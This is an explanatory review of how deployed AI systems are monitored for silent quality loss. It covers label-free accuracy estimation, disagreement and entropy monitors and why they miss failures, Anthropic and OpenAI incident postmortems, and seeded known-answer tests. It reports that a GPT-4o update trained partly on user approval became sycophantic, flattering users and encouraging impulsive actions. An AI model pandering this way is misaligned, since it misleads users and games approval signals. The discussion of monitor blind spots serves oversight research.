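*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating a classifier's accuracy on new cases without their correct answers is, in general, as hard as solving the task itself. The proof considers an operator who knows everything about past cases, including the correct answers, and everything about new cases except the correct answers. If the classifier can be of any kind, this operator can determine its accuracy on the new cases only if a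 further assumption fixes how likely each answer is to be correct for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also write down the best possible classifier.

No single method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled outputs works for every kind of change, even when the logs do change. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two changes that produce identical unlabelled data. For a simpler example, suppose that half of all applications are sound, and that 90% of sound applications and 40% of faulty ones come from people with a good credit record. A system that accepts everyone with a good record and rejects everyone else accepts 65% of applications and is right 75% of the time. One month it accepts 80%, and the logs fit two explanations. If the share of sound applications has risen, and the 90% and 40% rates are unchanged, accuracy has risen to 84%. If more people with good records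 have applied, and a credit record means what it did before, accuracy has fallen to 73%.

Sending the system extra test cases does not help if nobody knows their correct answers. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that even unlimited unlabelled queries can't eliminate the error in an accuracy estimate unless the labelled cases already determine the remaining answers. In the proof, a developer picks at random one of the rules that fit the labelled cases. If that rule is the true one, the model makes no mistakes, and otherwise it makes some, but the evaluator sees the same behaviour either way. A few labels can be enough when the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern, but those in credit and grant decisions rarely do.

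Most real changes in the data are partly visible in the scores a monitor tracks. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) studies monitors that reduce each case to one score and check whether the pattern of scores changes, and it describes changes in the data that leave this pattern intact. A follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), splits any change into a part that shows up in the monitored score and a part that doesn't, and measures both. Designers can choose a score that makes one particular change fully visible, but other changes may still not show up in it.

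Experiments with injected changes agree with the theory. When Solozobov altered a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, label-free monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the one that altered only the link between inputs and fraud. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar test in which this kind of change left every label-free metric exactly the same. The test's design guaranteed that result, so it can't show how often real failures leave these metrics unchanged. Fraudsters do have a reason to cause such failures, and Solozobov notes that they adapt their methods while imitating the statistics of legitimate transactions.

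### Assuming that correct answers have not changed

Every label-free method gets around the two-worlds argument with an assumption that rules out the second world. The most common assumption is that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. An operator can then estimate current accuracy by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose the screening system was right on 95% of applications from companies and 70% of those from sole traders. If the share of sole traders rises from 20% to 50%, its estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

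Reweighting requires old labelled cases of every kind that now arrives, because it cannot adjust for a kind of applicant who never applied before. The data must also still describe applicants correctly. If a broken web form recorded half of the companies as sole traders, the estimate would fall even though the applicants were the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tries to handle population changes and data quality faults that occur together.

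### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy. If a system is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. An average of 87% over 1,000 decisions then means about 870 are right.

Neural networks are often overconfident, and recalibrating them on old data may not be enough for new data. Garg and colleagues therefore developed average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

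1. Run the system on labelled cases and note its error rate, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence level below which 10% of those cases lie, for example 0.62.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.62. If 18% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The share of cases below the threshold has to match the share that the system gets wrong, but they need not be the same cases. The method therefore tolerates overconfidence as long as the two shares still match when the old threshold is applied to new cases.

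Garg and colleagues recalibrated the models on old data, then compared several methods of estimating their accuracy. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. "Disagreement" is the share of cases on which two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, give different answers.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
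|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate of the three in every row, but it was off by 11 points when the images showed kinds of animal or plant absent from the model's training data, and by 18 points on a similar test with objects. An operator would most want a reliable estimate when such unfamiliar cases start to arrive.

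Confidence-based estimates fail completely when confidence no longer depends on the correct answer. After the file mix-up in the threshold model, average confidence would still give an estimated selective accuracy of 88.7%, although the actual figure had dropped to 50%. Solozobov describes the problem as circular because these estimates rely on calibration, but a change in the correct answers destroys calibration and usually leaves the estimates too high.

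Better calibration can correct milder errors. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. This also lets them estimate measures other than accuracy.

For language models, the errors tend to be larger. *Entropy Sentinel* tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. The best version of thresholded confidence missed the true accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark by a median of 8 points. The paper's own estimator had a median error of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when trained on one labelled benchmark, and 6 to 16 points when trained on four.

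The estimate for a whole benchmark could be accurate even when the scores for single answers barely separated right from wrong, because individual errors cancelled out in the average. Such a tool might therefore identify a weak subject area but not the wrong answers in it. On conversations with real users, the estimates tracked another model's grades for only four of the nine models.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

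Two different answers can't both be right, so if two models disagree on 18% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, even if the inputs or the rules have changed. Operators usually want to infer the converse, that little disagreement means few errors, but this requires an assumption about how the models err. Two models that each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong will disagree on 18% of cases if their errors are independent, but will never disagree if they always err on the same cases.

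Agreement between two leading language models may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can even rise after the data changes while predictions are consistently wrong. It combines a specialised model with a broadly trained one to get a more independent reference, which generally gave better estimates than earlier methods.

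The disagreement monitor of Nguyen and colleagues, called D3M, raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. It too works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a network on labelled cases. Its last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case, and the deployed model uses their average. Sampling from this range imitates a set of alternative models that fit the training data about equally well.
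2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar cases that they held back from training, and count how often each alternative's answers differ from those of the deployed model. They record the highest disagreement rate and repeat this for many batches. This step needs no labels.
3. **Deploy.** They compute the same figure for a batch of live cases. The alarm goes off if the figure is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% on familiar data.

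The tests at this setting used data that had changed in ways known to harm the model. With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the harm 99% of the time for tissue images from other hospitals, 74% for newly collected photographs and 69% for heart patients at other hospitals. With batches of ten, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-patient results varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50, so a single installation could do much better or worse than average.

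The proof that disagreement tracks harm assumes that the correct answers have not changed and that live cases are not too different from familiar ones. If the eligibility rules changed overnight, some correct answers would change, but the alternative models would disagree exactly as much as before.

D3M can also fail when the correct answers stay the same. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar cases as on new ones, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is more likely when the deployed model was poorly trained. They also say that the method does not yet work for models that classify cases by following a prompt, which excludes many systems built on language models.

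### A conversation that goes wrong while its replies stay consistent

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question that depended on everything so far, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. A program computed the correct answers. Each model went through 30 conversations in two versions. In one version, the model saw the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

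With the full conversation history, all three models answered about 60% of questions correctly at first, but only about 10% from turn 21 onward. With the summary, they answered 65–71% correctly over turns 21–100. Harder questions can't explain the fall, because in conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over the same turns was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary.

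Şenol also computed three measures of quality that need no correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered each question three times so that its replies could be compared:

| Measure for GPT-4o-mini, full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: how similar the three replies' reasoning is | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
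| Consistency: how often the three answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A model that has settled on a wrong stock count can reason from it without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong total each time. Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. An alarm for any change in stability could have detected that rise, but replies can become more alike whether they are right or wrong.

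Şenol then fed the measures to five standard detectors (CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN), which compare recent values with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the difference is large or persistent. Their thresholds were set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of conversations whose difficulty did not change. None of the detectors gave a robust warning across models. Accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before any detector had a baseline, and it also collapsed in the conversations that were meant to define normal behaviour.

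The version with summaries avoided this problem, so it was a fairer test of whether detectors could identify when the questions became harder. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations where they did for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma. It also raised an alarm in some of the 12 conversations whose difficulty stayed the same, 6 for Llama and 3 for Gemma. Even CUSUM with access to the true accuracy detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma.

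This was partly because the design prevented any alarm before turn 40. When Şenol later removed this delay, a detector using true accuracy caught 13 to 15 of 18 changes, depending on the model. The same detector using coherence caught 5 to 8.

A single conversation also contains little data. Suppose a detector averages correctness over the last W turns of m conversations. To catch a fall from accuracy p₀ to p₁, the fall must be at least

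(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ √(mW)

Here z₁ is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six pooled conversations and 5 for eighteen. In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, the corresponding figures were about 50, 20 and 10 points, but the scheduled changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30. Pooling conversations would therefore help if their accuracy falls at about the same turn. The main collapse was a fall of 53 points, so lack of data does not explain why the quality measures missed it.

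In a separate experiment, Şenol took 48 mathematics problems from an existing collection that splits each problem into pieces, and revealed the pieces over four to nine turns. Keeping their own earlier replies in view cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Mistral tended to keep asking for more information after it had received everything it needed, which an operator would have seen in the abstention rate. Şenol also measured how often each model held back when it would have answered without its earlier replies in view. This measure was weakly linked to lost accuracy, and only because of Mistral's results. An abstention alarm might therefore detect a fault in one model but miss a similar fault in another.

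These models are small or old by current standards, and the tasks all have exact answers. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger open model, was too accurate on even the hardest questions to fit the study's design, so newer models may stay accurate for longer. Şenol suggests asking a question again without the conversation history and comparing the two answers, but did not test this as a monitor. Şenol also did not record the probabilities that the models gave to each word, so we don't know whether entropy would have given a warning.

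### Entropy as an early warning

A model's predictive entropy is low when it assigns most of the probability to one next word. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) reports that entropy can fall before performance does when models are trained on their own output. Zhang trained a small language model on simple stories, then trained each new generation partly, and later entirely, on text generated by the previous one.

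Zhang measured entropy on the same 2,000 prompts after each generation. The warning point was the generation in which entropy fell below half its original value. The collapse point was the generation in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there. The warning came first in all five runs, at a median of generation 4, compared with generation 6 for the collapse.

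The lead depends partly on these definitions, because a fivefold rise is a late point at which to declare a collapse. Zhang's results for GPT-2, an older and larger model, show the difficulty:

| Generation | Entropy, no real text added | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
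| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real text, entropy fell by a quarter in two generations while perplexity improved, so the fall in entropy was an early sign. But entropy didn't halve until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its best value. With 10% real text, entropy halved by generation 2 but the model never collapsed, so an operator using Zhang's threshold would have had a false alarm.

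Zhang also reports that entropy fell before accuracy did in an image classifier trained on its own labels. But the labels in that experiment were sharpened, meaning they were made more confident than the model's predictions, which directly lowers entropy.

Two differences may explain why Zhang found an early warning and Şenol did not. Zhang used the same prompts every time, so any change in entropy had to come from the model, whereas the question and preceding text changed at every turn in Şenol's conversations. Zhang also had a healthy original model as a baseline, while Şenol's conversations began to go wrong almost at once.

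The failures also differ. When a model trains on its own text, rare words and phrasings gradually disappear, so falling entropy directly reflects the damage. In a conversation, the model stays the same but carries a wrong number forward, and it could write just as confidently about the right one. This difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because GPT-4o-mini's replies also became more alike as it failed, and its entropy may have fallen as well.

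An operator would also need to know in advance whether high or low entropy signals a fall in accuracy. In *Entropy Sentinel*, wrong answers usually had higher entropy than right ones, whereas in Zhang's experiments low entropy was the warning sign. An alarm for high entropy would miss the collapse Zhang describes, and an alarm for low entropy could go off when questions become easier.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested entropy on loops, a failure with a definite starting point in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. They allowed each monitor false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. They set the monitors based on entropy or word probabilities to go off when confidence was high, because models generate loops with high confidence. These monitors warned of a loop hardly more often than random alarms would have.

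Small classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better. For two of the three models, they gave a warning before most loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead, but for the third they mostly gave it after the loop had begun. De Negri and colleagues trained these classifiers on responses with the start of each loop marked, so the early warning depended on labelled examples of loops.

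## Degradations in deployed systems and how they were found

Experiments can show that a metric may miss a fall in quality, but only operators know what their dashboards displayed when a deployed system got worse. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such episodes. Both describe what their evaluations (tests of answer quality on prepared tasks) had shown, but only one account covers operational metrics in detail.

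### Complaints about Codex while its metrics looked normal

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reports that neither the team's own use of the product nor its top-line product metrics gave any immediate evidence of a problem. Some users said tasks took much longer than they expected, but measured latency had improved over time. The number of turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady.

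The users' reports and the latency metric may both have been accurate. In a few of the sessions users reported, the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer timeouts. Tibo does not say how the team measures latency, but if a log records the time for each response, ten quick failures appear as ten fast responses, even though the user has waited for all of them.

In late October, nearly six weeks after the launch, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to the complaints full time. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the hardware it had run on, and they worked through more than 100 reports a day. They found several small faults:

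- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results in evaluations. A statistical model of hourly user retention gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the hardware.
- When a conversation nearly fills the model's memory, Codex replaces it with a summary that the model has written. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each further summary in a session, and the share of sessions with such summaries had been rising.
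- A bug in the code that constrains the model's output sometimes made it switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Two of these faults had therefore left traces in data that OpenAI could collect without labels. But top-line figures are averages over all hardware and sessions, and the team found the patterns only after it had learned from complaints where to look.

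The case is weaker evidence of silent degradation than it first appears. Tibo found no single large cause of a steady decline, and thinks part of the change came from how people used Codex, with more summaries and more connected external tools. Tests of every version of the program since 0.40, and of two months of prompt changes, showed no loss. The metrics may have looked normal partly because average quality had fallen very little.

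### Changes that made Claude Code faster or briefer

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, each intended to save time or text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how each made the tool worse.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which influences how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests before release, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much lower latency on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April Anthropic raised the default again. It gives no latency figures from live use,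 but if latency fell as it had in the tests, a latency dashboard would have shown an improvement for almost five weeks.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the program resumes a session that has been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the restart faster and cheaper. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

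This bug probably did change an operational metric. Claude Code normally stores the processed text of a conversation so that the next request costs less. Once the bug removed the reasoning, the stored text no longer matched the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company does not say whether its monitoring detected the change. Even if it did, engineers seeing higher costs would have suspected an efficiency problem before worse programming.

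On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

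Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many staff had been using a different version from the public one. The company has since promised to move more staff to the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to the prompt, and gradually release any change that might trade quality for something else.

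Logs can record how an agent works as well as its speed and volume. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms fit the causes it identified. Operators can easily measure how much an agent reads before it edits without using labels, but they have to know that this behaviour matters. Less reading could also mean that the tasks had become simpler.

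### Three faults in Claude's infrastructure

In August and September 2025, an earlier series of faults affected the servers that run Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what caused the faults and why evaluations missed them, but does not report what happened to latency, error rates or abstentions. These may have stayed flat, or changed without anyone linking the change to the faults.

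On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

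Two more faults followed in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. New code for choosing the next word also exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. This bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable word. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic does not give the share of requests affected by either fault. A chip takes about as long to produce a wrong word as a right one, so these two faults probably did not change latency much.

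Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Sampling error may be another reason. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of 1,000 test questions right, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers. The expected score falls to 89.3%, a drop smaller than the ordinary sampling error of about one point. A fault that ruined 16% of answers would lower the score to 75.6%, an obvious drop, but only if the test questions passed through the faulty router. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives this routing error as an example of what they should catch.

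Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

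Anthropic fixed the router, reversed the two other changes, and added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also replaced the approximate method of finding the most probable words with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably.

### A GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that user feedback can mislead too. The update made the model behind ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it pandered to users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that evaluations before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Such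 tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. Early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

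The A/B test was a poor check on this update because the training had used similar information. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If training teaches a model to earn approval, high approval in a test is weak evidence that its answers are good.

OpenAI's account does not mention latency or abstention. It also leaves open whether the model became worse at telling when users were right or only became more inclined to praise them either way. Readers could tell which happened only if OpenAI published how often the model agreed with users who were right and how often it agreed with users who were wrong.

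OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over qualitative doubts even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a bad version reaches a very large number of users even if it is live for only two or three days.

### Which metrics stayed flat, and who noticed

The table separates what the operators report about operational metrics from what they leave out. The last column gives the number of days from the change to the first fix or the start of a rollback.

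| Degradation | Operational metrics | Evaluations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, several small faults | Top-line metrics normal, latency improved | Slight losses, found during the investigation | Not stated |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Latency lower in tests, live figures not stated | Slight loss, known before release | 34 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | More cache misses, other metrics not stated | Did not reproduce the problem at first | 15 |
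| Claude Code, word limits | Not stated | No loss before release, 3% on one later test | 4 |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Not stated | Did not capture the problem | 30 |
| Claude, misplaced characters | Not stated | Did not capture the problem | 8 |
| Claude, compiler bug | Not stated | Did not capture the problem | 9 for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | Usage favourable in A/B test, latency not stated | Generally good | 4 |

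Codex is the only documented case in which operational metrics were normal while users were complaining, and it is also the case where the loss of quality is least certain. The other rows show that evaluations can miss a degradation, but not that an alarm on latency or abstention would have missed it.

User complaints helped expose all of these problems. People who chat or write code with a model read its answers and can often see that something is wrong, but complaints are less likely to work as a safeguard for other kinds of system. An applicant whom the screening system wrongly rejects sees a single decision and has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive programming but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

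### Notices of "degraded performance"

Status pages report many more incidents than postmortems do, but in much less detail. On 27 July 2026, OpenAI announced slow responses, timeouts and interrupted output for two of its smaller models, and reported the problem fixed two hours later. OpenAI's *We’re seeing elevated latency, timeouts, and interrupted streaming across gpt 5.1 mini* (2026) does not explain how the company noticed, but latency and error monitoring measures these symptoms directly. The notice gives no sign that the answers were worse.

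OpenAI gave the same label, "degraded performance", to an incident with its 6.1 Sol model on 27 October 2026. The opening notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), lists three affected services and announces an investigation, but gives no cause or symptoms. OpenAI does not appear to have published an explanation since. The incident could have involved slow answers, bad answers or both, so it is not evidence for or against silent degradation.

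In another incident, OpenAI did say that quality was the problem. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the company's updates, shows that OpenAI opened an investigation on 15 May after reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, and applied a fix about eight hours later. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes the head of Codex as saying that two issues over roughly the previous 48 hours could explain the decline. OpenAI did not publish what the issues were. Again, the notice mentions users' reports but no alarm.

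No operator in these cases says that an operational alarm was the first sign of worse answers. Pandey's pipeline, which switched to a simpler model under load, comes closest, because spikes in its slowest response times coincided with worse decisions. However, companies have little reason to write about a fault that an alarm caught within minutes, so such cases may be underreported.

### Frequent alerts from a weak sepsis model

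Such problems predate language models. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

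At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model was better than chance, but it still missed two thirds of them. A count of alerts would have shown that the system was active, but not that it was missing these cases. The study does not document a decline, because nobody had shown that the model once worked better at this hospital.

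A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), assessed the model using only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. With this restriction, the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from other patients fell close to chance. The model may therefore have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, in which case the predictions that looked best came too late to help.

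### How often failures are silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reviews 50 incidents, of which 36 come from public records such as court documents, regulators' filings and company postmortems, and 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed. Bajaj classes 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

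| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 72 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 | 48 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 720 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 120 |

The 53% does not estimate how often deployed systems fail silently, because the collection includes only incidents that became public. Bajaj acknowledges that court cases and regulators' filings over-represent severe harm. Failures that an alarm caught early seldom reach a court, which raises the share of silent failures in the collection, but failures that nobody ever noticed can't appear at all, which lowers it. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

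The silent share also depends on Bajaj's definition, which counts every evaluation failure as silent because the measuring system is itself what failed. Without the five evaluation failures, the silent share is 14 of 31 incidents, or 45%. A second person labelled the type of failure for 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent.

Many of the incidents also differ from the failure that concerns an operator of the screening system, in which a system that once discriminated well between cases stops doing so. These include a lawyer's use of court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Both did great harm without setting off an alarm.

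The absence of silent infrastructure failures is only weak support for operational monitoring because it rests on four incidents. Bajaj's typical examples of infrastructure failures are slow responses, exhausted memory and server errors, all of which standard monitoring measures. Anthropic's 2025 faults were also in the infrastructure, but users noticed them and the company's evaluations did not detect them.

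Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that operators could have detected if they had installed the right monitor. Bajaj judges that most of the evaluation, drift and integration failures in the collection belong to the second group. For example, a check for outdated documents could have revealed that a system was answering from an old index.

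## Tests that use cases with known answers

Known-answer tests let operators find bad decisions without relying on users to complain. Operators can hide the test cases among live ones, write them in pairs or grade them by difficulty. They can also break a copy of the system to check whether their monitors react.

### Fictitious applications in the live queue

The operator might seed the screening system by writing 20 sound and 20 faulty applications a month and submitting them through the same web form that real applicants use. The operator would keep a private list of the correct decisions and withdraw the fictitious applications before anyone pays out money. In the example from the first section, the system accepted 9% of faulty applications in the earlier month and 45% in the later one. It would have accepted about two of the 20 faulty seeds in the earlier month and nine in the later one,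 while its commit rate stayed at 90%.

The seeds must include both faulty and sound cases. A system that had started to reject everything would catch all 20 faulty seeds, so only the sound ones would reveal the problem.

A seed tests only the parts of the system it passes through. A seed submitted through the web form goes through the same routing, database lookups and time limits as a real application. If the operator instead gives complete files directly to the model, the test will miss a broken credit feed or a faulty join that attaches files to the wrong applicants. Testing the lookups takes more work, because the operator also has to plant matching records in the databases.

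If the eligibility rules change and the operator updates the list of correct decisions, seeded cases will show whether the system still applies the old rules, which no label-free method can do. They can't detect changes the operator doesn't know about, such as a new fraud method that no seed imitates.

### Threat images and covert tests at airports

US airport security has relied on seeded cases for more than 20 years. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened or oversaw the screening of more than 708 million passengers and 1.6 billion carry-on bags at about 450 airports in 2015. Bag counts and waiting times can't show whether screeners missed a weapon, and a passenger who gets one through has no reason to report it.

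TSA uses known threats to test its screening in two ways. Threat image projection displays a fictional gun or explosive on the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener identifies it. In covert tests, role players try to take prohibited items through a checkpoint. A projected image tests only the person watching the screen, whereas a role player's bag also tests the machine and any search that follows.

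In 2003 TSA had little information on how well its screeners detected threats, and most of it came from covert tests. *Airport Passenger Screening*, published that year, reports that TSA considered a covert test a "snapshot" of a screener's ability at one moment, not a measure of performance. TSA was not using threat image projection but planned to activate it fully.

Two years later, *Aviation Security* reported that covert tests had found weaknesses at airports of all sizes, with both government and private screeners. It warned that the results could not by themselves measure the performance of any one airport or screener. TSA projected threat images only on the machines for carry-on bags, so it had no threat-image data for checked baggage. GAO also found that TSA had not yet set a target for covert-test results, so nobody had decided what score would count as a failure.

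Official detection rates are hard to find. In 2016 GAO withheld screeners' scores on threat images and on covert tests with prohibited items because the data were sensitive, classified or possibly unreliable. In a report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), auditors said they could not obtain data on screeners' performance from the countries they visited. The public record therefore shows that a large agency has kept using seeded cases, but not how accurately those cases measure detection.

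A testing programme can itself be faulty. TSA identified deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, according to a 2019 report by GAO, whose staff observed 26 covert tests. In 2017 the Inspector General of TSA's parent department ran separate covert tests and found deficiencies in how screeners performed. An operator could likewise ask someone outside the team to write and submit some of the seeds.

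### Keeping the cases realistic

Invented applications may be easier than real ones, especially if one person writes them all. A score of 95% on the seeds is then a poor measure of accuracy on live work, but a fall from 95% to 80% on the same seeds still shows that the system has changed. To make seeds more realistic, the operator can alter the names and dates in old applications whose outcomes are known, much as threat image projection adds one artificial object to a real bag. However, these applications under-represent people the lender refused, because their outcomes are unknown.

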